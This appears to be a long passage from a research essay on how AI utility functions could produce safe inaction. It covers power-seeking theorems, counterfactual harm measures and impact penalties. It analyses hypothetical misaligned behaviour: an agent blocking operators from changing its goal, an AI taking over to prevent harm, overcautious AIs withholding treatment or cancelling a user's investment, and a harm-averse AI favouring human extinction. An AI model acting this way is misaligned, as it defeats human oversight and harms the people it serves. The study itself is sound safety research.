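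Suppose the program prefers a better membership and prefers to save the user money, but weighs the two inconsistently. An observer could say that it just likes agreeing to things, but if it does have those two preferences, both the program and its makers have a reason to change how it weighs them. Grace expects the result to be a tidier version of the same preferences. An agent that is indifferent to buying red balls at any price from 10 to 15 blue balls will probably settle on a price of about 12, and is much less likely to come to prefer one exact sequence of purchases. She thinks consistent agents will usually pursue their goals more forcefully because they waste less effort.

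Grace does not know how strong this pressure is, and notes that humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years. She also accepts that someone could deliberately build an agent that cares only about carrying out a particular policy. An agent that really had the harm-and-impact function would be similar. Its preferences would already be consistent, so the pressure would have nothing to correct. The pressure matters more if training produces a mixture, such as a strong drive to finish tasks and a weak, erratic preference for inaction. Making those preferences consistent could easily remove the one for inaction.

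The claim that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid losing strategies is also disputed. Tarsney doubts it and cites critics including Thornley, who denies that any theorem establishes it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that an agent's preferences fit expected utility maximisation if and only if they satisfy four axioms. The theorem is not about losing strategies, so showing that breaking an axiom leads to losses takes a separate argument. Thornley thinks this argument fails for completeness, the axiom that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

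Suppose someone cannot choose between a job in Lagos and a job in Lima, and still could not choose if the Lagos job paid a dollar more. The person is not indifferent between the jobs, because an extra dollar would break an exact tie. They might trade the Lagos job for the Lima job, then trade back for the Lagos job at a dollar less. Each trade seems permissible, but together they lose the person a dollar. The person can avoid this by never accepting an option that is worse than one they already turned down. Thornley argues that an agent following such a rule never has to act against its preferences, if its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the choices ahead.

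No utility function represents this person's preferences, although a policy-matching function would fit their behaviour. The theorem is about preferences, including those between options the person never faces, while a policy-matching function only has to reproduce their choices. An agent with incomplete preferences could therefore be capable and hard to exploit without having any utility function, gerrymandered or not.

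### Preferences about more than the future

Byrnes proposes an AI whose preferences depend partly on histories. In his sketch, the AI scores each plan on how well it fits the concept "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and how well it fits "the humans will remain in control", then combines the scores, perhaps as a weighted average. The paperclip score depends only on the final state of the world, but the control score depends on the whole history. Humans could "wind up in control" after the AI had disempowered them for a century, but they would not have remained in control.

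The harm-and-impact function can combine preferences about future states with preferences about other things, as long as it scores histories, and this requires no unusual theory of rationality. Byrnes notes that people have both kinds of preference and still invented rocket engines. He concedes that an AI that cared only about future paperclips would make more of them than one with both kinds. A commenter on his post objected that the proposal is too abstract to test, and asked for a toy environment with a mathematical definition of humans remaining in control. The harm-and-impact function has a formula, but the same objection applies to H and I until someone defines them.

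Utilities over actions can also describe useful agents. Suppose a reference program always makes the most profitable trade. A designer could define a second agent that scores 1 for copying that trade when it is legal, 1 for making no trade when it is illegal, and 0 for anything else. This policy-matching function is as contrived as the one for the twitching robot, but it describes a competent, law-abiding trader, so the usual objection that the twitching robot is useless does not apply.

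### Rare among possible utility functions

One way to make "gerrymandered" precise is to say that very few utility functions would lead an agent to do nothing. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, use Pac-Man to explain a common method of counting utility functions. Suppose the game can end with a ghost killing Pac-Man, with a cherry or with an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. Death gets the 10 in two of them and a fruit gets it in the other four, so survival is best under two-thirds of the assignments.

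*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves a general result of this kind for agents that move among a finite set of states and collect a reward in each. Suppose the futures available after choice A include a relabelled copy of those available after choice B. Then, roughly, at least as many ways of rearranging the rewards among the states favour A as favour B. Shutdown usually leads to a single state that the agent can never leave, so most rearrangements favour avoiding it.

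By the same method, if inaction leads to one outcome and the available actions lead to 99 others, inaction is best under 1% of the rearrangements, provided no two utilities are equal. But each of the other outcomes is also best under 1% of them, including one in which paperclips fill the galaxy. Maximising paperclips is the standard example of a simple goal, so being rare in this sense does not make a function contrived.

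The count also depends on what the utility function can distinguish. Suppose a machine first presses a red or a blue button, then a left or a right one. Red freezes its screen permanently. After blue, the left and right buttons produce different pictures. If utility depends only on what appears on the screen, there is one possible history after red and two after blue, so blue is best under two-thirds of the assignments. If utility also depends on which buttons the machine presses, there are two histories after each colour, so blue is best under only half and the tendency to keep the screen working disappears.

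A randomly chosen utility function over complete histories of actions and observations generally creates no tendency to survive or gain power. The behaviour that maximises it usually looks like random twitching. The power-seeking theorems are about functions over states or observations, where the agent's acts do not matter in themselves, so they do not apply to a constructed function that scores those acts.

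Thorstad (2026) makes a similar objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent can do things such as count sheep but can never leave. If the network is large enough, most rearrangements of the rewards favour entering it. Defenders of the counting argument could accept this, but then designers could make agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. Or they could say that an intelligent agent would see the sheep-counting states as much the same and value them alike, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

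The counting argument can therefore be gerrymandered too. Inaction looks more common when one harmless outcome is split into a thousand than when the thousand are merged into one. Thorstad adds that we learn little about an agent by rearranging its values. He would help an elderly woman across the street and would not rob, murder or blackmail her. Most rearrangements of these values favour a crime, but that does not make him lucky not to be a criminal, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random. Training does not assign an AI's values at random either, though how reliably it instils the intended ones is a separate question.

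Dmitri Gallow, whose work Thorstad draws on, uses a different measure. He supposes that an agent's desires about each complete history of the world come from independent random draws, with the same average for every history. He finds that such an agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance, keep its desires unchanged and give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. Independence is a strong assumption, since it means we can't infer from an agent's hatred of one flooded city how it feels about an almost identical flood. The harm-and-impact function breaks this assumption by giving all harm states the same score, but so does any function based on a category, however natural the category is.

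Tarsney assumes less, treating a utility function as randomly generated if swapping utilities between outcomes leaves the probabilities unchanged, no range of utility assignments has zero probability, and the agent is almost certain not to be indifferent to everything. He proves that an agent with such a function is more likely to choose one option over another if the first allows everything the second does and something more. When neither option allows everything the other does, which one the agent is more likely to choose depends on what kinds of utility functions are common.

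His proof compares two powers an agent could have over 10 possible outcomes. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and makes the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3 in 12, leaving each of the others at 1 in 12. If an agent assigns a utility of 1 to nine outcomes and 0 to the tenth, its expected utility is 1 with the first power and about 0.92 with the second. If it assigns 1 to one outcome and 0 to the rest, its expected utility is about 0.11 with the first power and 0.25 with the second.

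Tarsney calls these agents "easy to please" and "hard to please". An agent with the harm-and-impact function is easy to please if ε is small and few outcomes contain harm, because all the others score close to 1. It should therefore especially value the power to rule out the worst outcomes, and the takeover in the earlier example is an extreme use of that power. We can predict this from how the function distributes its scores, but not from the fact that the function is rare.

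### Long to describe

We can also judge how contrived a utility function is by the length of its description. Suppose an agent receives one of two signals before each of 10 actions, and chooses between two actions each time. It can face 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 sequences of signals. If a coin toss decides the action for each sequence, writing down the policy takes about 2,046 bits, and its policy-matching function is at least as long. The all-or-nothing function for permanent inaction is much less contrived by this measure, because it fits in one sentence.

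By this standard, permanent inaction is not contrived at all. Shah expects that an agent maximising an explicitly written utility function will usually pursue goals, because such a function must be fairly simple and simple functions seem particularly likely to describe goals. Permanent inaction is an exception because it is simple but gives the agent nothing to achieve.

The harm-and-impact function is harder to judge. Its formula takes two lines, but "harm" and "impact" stand for definitions that could be very long. A full definition of human welfare would also be long, and few people would call it gerrymandered. Length seems suspicious when it comes from exceptions. If a designer excluded injuries on Tuesdays from H to stop the agent from interfering in some test, the extra clause would have nothing to do with what harm is. Restricting H to harm that the agent causes also adds a clause,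 but courts and ordinary speakers already make that distinction.

The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. If a system has already learned what people mean by harm, a designer may only need to point to that concept. Byrnes expects an AI to learn abstract concepts as people do, by reading books or watching videos. He considers what would happen in strange situations where such a concept breaks down to be an important open question. A short description does not make H reliable, because the learned concept may be wrong in cases the designer never considered.

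### Empty of prediction

A third complaint is that a contrived function predicts nothing. This complaint applies to the policy-matching function if someone constructs it only after watching the agent. If the robot had twitched left instead of right, the same method would have produced another function that fit equally well.

Moral philosophers have debated a similar device, called consequentializing. Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. To consequentialize a rule such as "keep your promises", philosophers rank outcomes so that obeying the rule always has the best result. They do this by counting the act of breaking a promise as a very bad part of the outcome.

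Suppose Ana can stop Ben from breaking a promise only by breaking one of her own. A rule against breaking promises forbids this, so her ranking must put "Ben breaks his promise" above "Ana breaks hers". If Ben faces the reverse choice, his ranking must put them the other way round. No single ranking can do both, so each person needs a separate one. Similarly, an agent that counts all harm equally may cause some harm to prevent more, while one that counts only the harm it causes will not harm one person to stop somebody else from harming five.

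Critics say that if every moral theory can have such a ranking, we learn nothing about what a theory requires when it is called consequentialist. Defenders reply that a common format is still useful, for example for working out what a rule implies when the person using it is unsure of the facts. Calling a theory consequentialist is also more informative if only some rankings are allowed. If everyone must share the same ranking, Ana and Ben's rule does not fit. Nor does a theory on which all the available acts are sometimes wrong at once, since at least one of a finite number of acts is always best.

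The same reasoning applies to utility functions. "This agent maximises some utility function over histories" is compatible with anything the agent might do. "This agent maximises the harm-and-impact function, with this H, this measure of impact and an ε of 0.01" can be refuted. Given the probabilities in the earlier example, it predicts a takeover, so a mild warning instead would show it to be false. Even the all-or-nothing function for permanent inaction gives a definite prediction if someone states it in advance. The first claim is empty because it lets us choose the function after seeing the behaviour, which a designer who fixes the function beforehand can't do.

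### Whether an agent would acquire the goal and keep it

If a utility function is contrived, that can be evidence that an agent is unlikely to acquire it or keep it. Contrivance is not much of a defect in itself. Chess has arbitrary rules, and programs play it extremely well. An agent that perfectly maximised the harm-and-impact function would behave the same way whether or not the function's categories were natural.

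None of the measures above gives the relevant probability, which is how often a particular training process would produce the function. Turner and Tadepalli come closest, because their theorem covers training processes as well as perfect maximisers. They call a decision procedure retargetable if rearranging its settings can redirect it from one set of results to another. If every setting that leads to death has at least n distinct rearrangements that lead to survival, then at least n times as many settings favour survival as death. They speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they become more useful, because a general-purpose system must be able to take on many tasks.

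The theorem does not apply to a "stubborn" procedure, which chooses the same thing whatever its settings. A machine hard-wired to output nothing is stubborn in this sense, but it is not a capable agent. A designer who wants a capable agent with a goal of inaction needs a process that can produce many goals, and must then find the setting that produces this one. The theorem suggests that a setting picked blindly would probably produce a different goal. It does not cover how well a careful designer could choose.

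Training on ordinary tasks works against a preference for inaction. If a system is rewarded only for finishing tasks, the null action earns nothing, so the system will learn to avoid it. Rewarding only inaction would give it no reason to learn anything else. One way round this is to train a capable agent first, then train a second to copy it except where the first would do something forbidden. The trading agent could be trained this way, at very roughly twice the cost. But people would have to keep the first agent under control while the second learns, and they would have to recognise forbidden actions. Recognising them can be slow, since a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal, while a trader's profits are known every day.

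The system may also learn a goal that is similar to the intended one but not the same. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys themselves. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He argues that such errors become less likely as systems grow more capable and train in a wider range of situations, and that the known examples rely on very simple systems. If the intended goal were restraint, the same kind of error would be learning to avoid what the testers object to instead of learning to avoid harm. Both goals produce the same behaviour in every test where the testers notice the harm, so passing the tests would not show which one the system had learned.

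An agent that already has the goal has some reason to preserve it. Byrnes points out that a plan to stop deferring to humans would score badly on "the humans will remain in control", so his AI would reject the plan. He admits that this does not cover changes the AI makes by accident. An agent with the all-or-nothing function would not rewrite its goal either, because rewriting is an action.

If H contains all harm, the harm-and-impact function may make an agent resist changes to its goal. Suppose the operators want to replace the goal with one that would make the agent more useful but raise the chance of harm from 5% to 7%. Blocking the change would increase the agent's expected utility by 0.02, before the impact penalty. At ε = 0.01, the penalty cannot exceed 0.01, so the agent blocks the change. If H contains only harm that the agent causes, and standing by never counts as causing harm,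 the agent does nothing and the operators can replace its goal.

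## What counts as a harm state

Before using the harm-and-impact function, a designer must decide which outcomes belong in H. Suppose an AI manages treatment in a hospital, and one patient has a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. The AI can order a drug that raises her chance of survival to 80%, or take the null action and order nothing. Its choice depends on whose harm H covers, how severe the harm must be, over how long a period it counts, and whether H includes harm that the AI merely allows.

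### Whose harm, how severe and for how long

Suppose H, the set of harm states, contains every outcome in which the patient dies within a year, whatever the cause. Doing nothing then has an expected utility of 0.5. Ordering the drug has an expected utility of 0.8, minus an impact penalty of at most 0.008 if ε is 0.01, so the AI orders it.

Now suppose the drug makes every patient feel sick for a day, and H includes nausea. Ordering the drug then always leads to a harm state, so it scores zero. Doing nothing still scores 0.5, as long as patients who recover untreated suffer nothing that counts as harm. The AI therefore withholds the drug to avoid a day of nausea, and three in ten such patients die whom the drug could have saved.

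Counting only severe harm solves this problem but requires a cut-off. If H starts at 5 on a ten-point pain scale, a year at 4.9 counts as no more harmful than a year without pain, and a minute at 5 scores the same as death. The AI would leave a patient at 4.9 if giving her a painkiller had more impact than doing nothing. A designer could make the score fall gradually as harm gets worse, but then H would no longer be a set of outcomes that all score zero.

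When patients compete for treatment, it matters whose harm H covers. If the hospital has one dose left and H covers only this patient, the AI will take the dose from someone who needs it more. But if H covers everyone and every kind of harm, almost every history will contain some harm and score zero. *AgentDoG* (2026), a framework for diagnosing unsafe behaviour by AI agents, lists damage to privacy, finances, health, reputation and public debate as harms, along with an agent's failure to do its job, including through inaction and missed opportunities. That list is sensible in a diagnostic tool, but if a designer copied it into H, the null action would count as harmful whenever the AI could have helped.

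The period H covers matters because everyone dies eventually. If H includes all deaths and has no time limit, every history with people in it is a harm state. With a limit of one year, a drug that delays the patient's death until the thirteenth month scores as well as a cure.

William D'Alessandro discusses similar cut-offs in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (2024). He calls an AI safe if it does not "unduly" harm people, and leaves engineers, regulators and ethicists to decide what is undue. A demand never to harm anyone might permit no activity at all, because every action affects countless later events, some of them harmful. A rule against any act with some chance of serious harm has the same effect. A rule that tolerates risks below a threshold still gives the AI no reason to choose the less harmful of two acts above it, even if one would kill a thousand people and the other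 everyone. The harm-and-impact function needs no threshold for risk, but it also gives the AI no reason to prefer the smaller of two certain harms.

### Being worse off than otherwise

If the patient dies after the AI does nothing, the disease killed her, but if she dies after taking a drug, either the drug or the disease may have killed her. An H that contains every outcome in which she dies does not distinguish deaths caused by the drug from deaths caused by the disease. The most widely accepted way to distinguish them is the counterfactual comparative account, on which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it.

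In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson turn this account into a formula. They compare the agent's action with a default action, which need not be doing nothing. Suppose the agent takes action a and the patient ends up with outcome y. Let W be the patient's own utility function, and let y* be an outcome she might have had under the default action. The harm is then

h(a, y) = Σ P(y* | a, y) × max(0, W(y*) − W(y))

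The sum runs over every possible y*, and P(y* | a, y) is the probability that the default would have led to y*, given what actually happened. The "max" leaves out cases where she would have been no better off. Swapping W(y*) and W(y) gives the benefit. To calculate an action's expected harm in advance, the agent averages h over the action's possible outcomes.

The main example compares two drugs for a patient's disease. A gentle drug cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. A harsh drug cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. The table compares each drug with no treatment.

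| Option | Patients who survive | Would have died untreated but live | Would have lived untreated but die |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gentle drug | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Harsh drug | 80% | 40% | 10% |

If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the last two columns are the expected benefit and the expected harm. The figures assume that the allergy is independent of whether a patient would have recovered untreated, so half of the people the harsh drug kills would have lived without it.

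Richens and colleagues prove that the difference in expected utility between an action and the default equals the action's expected benefit minus its expected harm. This holds because any change in a person's utility is either a gain or a loss, so the average change is the average gain minus the average loss. For the gentle drug the difference is 0.3 − 0, and for the harsh drug it is 0.4 − 0.1, so both come to 0.3. An agent that maximises the patient's expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm for an equal amount of extra benefit. It has no reason to prefer the gentle drug, although doctors systematically do.

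Their remedy is the harm-penalised utility, V = W − λh, where λ is the agent's aversion to harm. The gentle drug scores 0.8 at every λ, while the harsh drug scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the agent prefers the gentle drug whenever λ is positive. If the harsh drug is the only one available, the agent gives it when λ is below 3 and leaves the patient untreated when λ is above 3.

The penalty can reduce expected harm with little loss of benefit. Richens and colleagues applied it to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole that other researchers had fitted to trial data. The most effective dose was 19.3 mg a day, and a λ of 100 lowered the chosen dose to 17.3 mg. Near the most effective dose, lowering the dose enough to cut expected harm by 90% reduced the drug's effect by only 2%.

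### Three agents with Alice's money

Harm aversion is different from ordinary caution. Richens and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, who has invested $80 in the stock market and expects a normally distributed return with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number K from 0 to 20, make a trade that adds exactly $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and give her back $80. The default is to leave the investment alone, so K = 1.

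An agent that maximises her expected return sets K to 20, for an average return of $2,000. But her return is negative about 16% of the time, and the agent would then turn a loss of $100 into a loss of $2,000. Its expected harm is about $158.

A risk-averse agent maximises the mean return minus λ times the variance. It takes smaller stakes as λ rises, and cancels the investment once λ passes about 0.0031. It never makes the $10 trade. At the switching point, the best stake and cancelling each score 80, while the trade scores 78.75 because it leaves all the market's variance in place. The objective penalises that variance as if the agent had caused it.

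A harm-averse agent maximises the mean minus λ times the expected harm. It sets K to 20 if λ is below about 11.9 and makes the $10 trade at any higher λ. The trade causes no harm because it never leaves Alice worse off than the default. Extreme aversion to harm therefore leads the agent here to look for improvements that harm no one, rather than to do nothing.

The harm-and-impact function resembles the risk-averse objective if H contains every outcome in which Alice loses money. Leaving the investment alone scores 0.84. Cancelling removes the chance of a loss and scores at least 0.99 if ε is 0.01, so the agent cancels. It gives up $20 of her expected return to protect her from a risk she chose to take.

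### Why a list of outcomes is not enough

On the counterfactual account, the outcome alone does not determine the harm. A death after the gentle drug involves no harm, but a death after the harsh drug has a harm of 0.5, because half of the people who die after taking it would have lived without treatment.

A designer might respond by putting "dies after taking the harsh drug" in H and leaving out "dies after taking the gentle drug". This works only while the drugs affect patients in the same way. Suppose the hospital begins to treat a different population, in which the only people allergic to the harsh drug are those who would have died anyway. The gentle drug now cures 80% of the patients who would have died, but kills 20% of those who would have recovered. Both drugs still save 80% of patients, but the gentle one now has an expected harm of 0.1 and the harsh one has none. With the old list,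 the AI still chooses the gentle drug.

Richens and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for any objective that scores only the circumstances, the action and the outcome. If there are at least two alternatives to the default, and the person's preferences among them depend on how things turn out, some change in how outcomes arise will make the objective favour a needlessly harmful action. "Needlessly harmful" means that another action would serve the person at least as well with less expected harm. Retraining the agent on the same objective after the change does not help. The harm-penalised utility never has this fault if λ is positive. The theorem shows only that such a change exists, not how often one will occur.

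The designer therefore needs a rule for identifying harm instead of a fixed list of harm states. The rule must take in the action, the outcome, a default action and a causal model of what the default would have led to. Its results also depend on whose model it uses. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines harm by the AI's own model of the world, and proves that an observer can work out approximately, from data, how much harm the AI believes its decisions cause. If that model is wrong, the AI may believe that a fatal drug is harmless.

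### Choosing the comparison

Whether an AI harms a patient by doing nothing while she dies depends on which default action is used for comparison. If the default is to do nothing, the AI has not harmed her, because its inaction is being compared with itself. If the default is to give the gentle drug, doing nothing has an expected harm of 0.3. Richens and colleagues accept both comparisons. A doctor who ignores guidelines that require the gentle drug harms the patient, while a passing bystander with no duty of care only fails to benefit her. A designer can make inaction harmless by choosing it as the default, but this amounts to deciding that the AI, like the bystander, has no duty of care.

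The comparison also fails when a second threat would soon have caused the same harm. Suppose the disease is certain to kill the patient at noon and the AI gives her a fatal overdose a minute earlier. She is hardly worse off than she would have been, so the formula gives almost no harm. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) describe a similar case, in which a military drone bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have destroyed it. They instead define an action as harmful, roughly, if it causes someone's utility to fall below a default level and an alternative would have caused a better outcome. Their test for causation can hold other actual facts fixed. Given that the disease had not yet killed the patient, she would have been alive without the overdose, so the overdose harmed her.

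People can dispute the default level, and Beckers and colleagues regard this as an advantage. If an AI that is more accurate than human doctors misses a tumour that a human would have found, the patient's family and the hospital can expect different standards of care and so disagree about whether the AI harmed him.

Richens and colleagues object that this account blames too many people. In their example, an officer does not try to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier dead. If the officer had tried, a different sniper would have shot the soldier. The causal account can hold fixed that this other sniper did not fire, so it counts the officer's inaction as harm. Their own solution to the problem of the waiting threat is to leave out effects that run through it, but someone has to decide when to do this. A thief who steals $1, and so prevents another thief from stealing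 $2, seems to harm the victim. A person who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture arguably does not harm him, although the two cases have the same causal structure.

Elizabeth Harman's account of harm is the closest philosophical match to a fixed H. On her account, a person harms someone by causing pain, discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. But this list doesn't cover a thief who takes half of a lottery jackpot, which harms the winner even though the winner is still rich and healthy. The philosopher Ben Bradley called the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it.

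Another objection is statistical. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, as Sawant and Stensrud (2025) point out in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*. A trial of the harsh drug would show 80% survival with it and 50% without. By the kind of calculation they use, these figures are consistent with any expected harm from 0 to 0.2, depending on how many of the allergic patients would have died without the drug.

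They also show that comparing treatments in pairs can produce a cycle. In their invented example, one-sixth of people with untreated tuberculosis die and the rest keep a latent infection. Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave the others with an extensively drug-resistant form. Weak antibiotics cure one-sixth without side effects and leave the others with a less resistant form. At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones, but at least two-thirds do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switched whenever a treatment helped at least as many people as it harmed could therefore go from no treatment to strong antibiotics and then to weak ones, which harm most patients compared with no treatment.

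The circle appears because the doctor counts patients and ignores how much each one gains or loses. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures the two separately, as a harm rate and a harm value. If the default stays the same, the harm-penalised utility avoids the circle because it gives each action a single number, but the measurement problem remains. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average utilities, which a trial can estimate and which cannot form a circle. On that measure, though, the gentle and harsh drugs are equally good.

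### From avoiding harm to extinction

D’Alessandro argues that an AI bound to avoid harm could come to favour human extinction. One of his targets is moderate deontology, a family of moral theories on which the reasons against harming are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting. The argument adapts one by the philosopher David Benatar:

1. Having a child creates someone who will feel both pain and pleasure.
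2. Causing pain is a way of harming, and causing pleasure is a way of benefiting.
3. Harming is wrong unless the benefits are dramatically greater than the harms.
4. For the child, the expected benefits of being born are not dramatically greater than the harms.
5. Having children is therefore wrong.

If everyone acted on the conclusion, humanity would die out. Benatar's own version relies on the claim that most lives are very bad, whereas in this version a life can be good on balance and still not good enough.

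The second premise is doubtful on the counterfactual account. A child who would otherwise never have existed has no alternative level of welfare for comparison, so it is hard to say that birth left the child worse off. The argument seems to need an account like Harman's, on which causing pain is enough to count as harm. One could also weaken the third premise so that benefits only have to be twice as great as harms. D'Alessandro thinks this might make having children permissible, but warns that the closer a theory comes to weighing harms and benefits equally, the less it looks like deontology.

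An AI that accepted the conclusion might simply refuse to help people have children. Most deontologists think moral rules govern each agent's own acts, so the AI would not be permitted to kill people to stop them from breaking the rules. D'Alessandro describes two ways the AI could still be dangerous.

Suppose the AI expects people to use it to settle other galaxies or create enormous numbers of digital minds. If its rule is to minimise the wrongs that it will ever commit, disabling about 10¹⁰ people now would be a much smaller wrong than helping to create 10²³ or more. If the rule also forbids wrongdoing along the way, the AI may look for methods that it does not class as wrong, possibly including non-lethal sterilisation. Alternatively, the AI might try to persuade other people to follow the rule, and if it is very persuasive, it might need to convince only a few leaders.

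D'Alessandro argues that if the AI switched itself off, its developers would probably replace it, and they might build the next system so that it cannot shut itself down. It is less clear whether an AI would feel responsible for its replacement. He compares an AI facing replacement by a slightly modified successor to a person who expects brain surgery to make them murderous. That person would presumably try to prevent the crimes, but D'Alessandro accepts that cases involving copies are contentious.

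He also concedes that most people would take a recommendation of extinction as strong evidence against their moral theory, but argues that we can't rely on an AI to do the same. Much of the argument depends on that last claim, because an AI that gave even modest weight to other moral theories would have good reason to reject the conclusion.

A similar result follows from the harm-and-impact function with fewer premises. The function gives no credit for benefits, so no benefit can offset a harm. Suppose H covers all future suffering by anyone but leaves out painless death. Curing the patient scores zero, because she or someone else will suffer later. Killing everyone instantly and painlessly could score as much as 1 − ε. If the designer adds death to H, every option scores zero. Limiting H to a set period or to severe harm would help, and so might limiting it to harm the agent does.

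### Doing harm and allowing it

If H contains only harm the agent does, inaction is the best choice at every penalty weight, provided that standing by never counts as doing harm. Whether it ever does depends on how doing harm is distinguished from allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* surveys the main proposals, and under each of them, standing by sometimes counts as doing harm.

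By one test, an agent merely allows a harm if it would have happened in the agent's absence. The disease would have killed the patient without any AI, so an AI that orders nothing merely allows her death. But suppose that if the hospital had not bought the AI, it would have employed a nurse who would have given her the drug. By this test, the AI kills her by doing nothing. Shelly Kagan's original example is a king who refuses to feed his younger brother. If the king had never existed, the brother would have inherited the throne and had food. The test also implies that a torturer merely allows his victim's suffering if a colleague would have tortured the victim in his place.

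By Jonathan Bennett's test, an agent does harm, rather than allowing it, if most of the ways it could have behaved would have avoided the harm. Most signals that the AI could send would not order the right drug, so by staying silent it only allows the patient to die. Suppose instead that she is on a ventilator that stops unless it receives a signal every minute, and that any signal will do. Almost all of the AI's options would then keep her alive, so by Bennett's test it kills her if it stays silent.

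Critics use a similar case against Bennett. A man stays still, so dust settles on an electric circuit and sets off a fatal explosion, yet he seems only to allow the death. But staying still can be a way of killing, as in Bennett's example of someone who finds himself sitting on another person's chest and stays there until she suffocates.

On Philippa Foot's account, an agent does harm by starting or continuing the sequence of events that leads to it, and allows harm by removing an obstacle to that sequence or failing to step in. Switching off a ventilator removes an obstacle, so an AI could switch one off without entering a harm state. Bennett and Warren Quinn would class the same action as doing harm. Jeff McMahan's middle position depends on who provided the protection and whether it needs continued effort. On his account, an AI that has been running the ventilator merely allows the patient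 to die if it stops, so the null action would keep its top score even if everyone on the hospital's life support died.

If a designer let ordinary people's judgements settle these cases, the answers would depend partly on the wording. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between treatment plans for a disease that was expected to kill 600 people. When one plan was described as saving 200 for certain, 72% chose it over a gamble that would save the same number on average. When the same plan was described as one in which 400 would die, 22% chose it. Cushman and colleagues reported that people's moral opinion of an agent's behaviour affects whether they class it as doing or allowing harm. An H learned from such judgements might therefore partly reflect what people think the AI should have done.

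The distinction between doing and allowing harm can also support inaction too strongly. Mogensen and MacAskill argue that if doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, people should do as little as possible. Even ordering a drug slightly changes when people conceive children, and therefore who is born. An AI that ordered one would help to cause everything those people suffer, whereas by doing nothing it would only allow other people to suffer. *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh 2025) reports their reason why the unforeseen benefits do not cancel the harms, which is that doing good has no special moral importance to match that of doing harm.

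Philosophers treat this as a problem for the distinction, but a designer who wants inaction might welcome it. The AI would let the patient die even if the drug had no known risks. Unruh replies that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it only when the act increases someone's risk in advance. A designer could use that condition to keep unforeseeable harms out of H. Only the impact penalty would then keep the AI from ordering a drug with no known risks.

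It also matters whether H includes harm from the AI's earlier acts. Suppose the AI orders the harsh drug in the morning, then learns at noon that the patient is allergic. It can cancel the order, with an impact of 0.02. If H includes harm from earlier acts, staying silent scores 0 and cancelling scores 0.9998 at an ε of 0.01, so the AI cancels. If H includes only harm from acts after noon, staying silent scores 1, which is higher than the score for cancelling, so the AI does nothing and the patient dies.

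Nathan Hanna's work on people who let themselves do harm suggests that neither answer is quite right. Someone who has poisoned a teapot must warn the one person about to drink from it, even if this means leaving five strangers to drown. But the poisoner must not drive over an unconscious person to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink. Failing to prevent harm from one's own earlier act seems worse than allowing other harm, but less bad than doing harm. H cannot represent this intermediate case, because the patient's death is either in the set or outside it.

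## Measuring impact against a world where the agent did nothing

The harm-and-impact function subtracts εI from the score of every harmless outcome. The values of I in the hospital examples, such as 0.02 for cancelling a drug order, were assumed. To calculate I, a designer must choose a world to compare with the actual one and a way to measure the difference between them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, call these choices the baseline and the deviation measure. Their experiments showed that a poor baseline can give an agent a reason to interfere that it would not have had without a penalty.

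### A world in which nobody switched on the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein propose the utility function

U = u − μR

Here u is the utility of a task, such as making paperclips, R is the impact, and μ is the penalty weight, which corresponds to ε. Because u has an upper limit and the penalty has none, success at the task cannot outweigh an enormous impact. The AI should be able to get close to the limit on u without much difficulty.

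The baseline is a world in which the AI never started. The AI has to treat that world as a real possibility, so Armstrong and Levinstein imagine the start signal travelling along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X be the event that the signal gets through and ¬X the event that it doesn't. R measures how much the likely future given X differs from the likely future given ¬X. R doesn't depend on how improbable ¬X is, because it compares only what would follow from each event.

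An AI that starts and then stays silent could still have an impact by this standard, because its owners might react differently to a silent machine than to one that never started. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest sealing the AI in a box that hides whether it is running. Any visible difference between the two worlds would then come from what the AI does.

The harder problem is that every action eventually changes the whole world. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's examples, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to count the breakfast as high-impact, since any number of small events could have tipped such an election. They therefore compare probabilities that the AI can estimate in advance, which leaves out effects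 that nobody could have predicted.

One of their measures describes the world with millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night sky at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Each combination of values, V, is a cell, and R is the largest change in the probability of any cell:

R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

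The hope is that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of these variables. Nobody has to measure them, because the AI estimates the probabilities itself.

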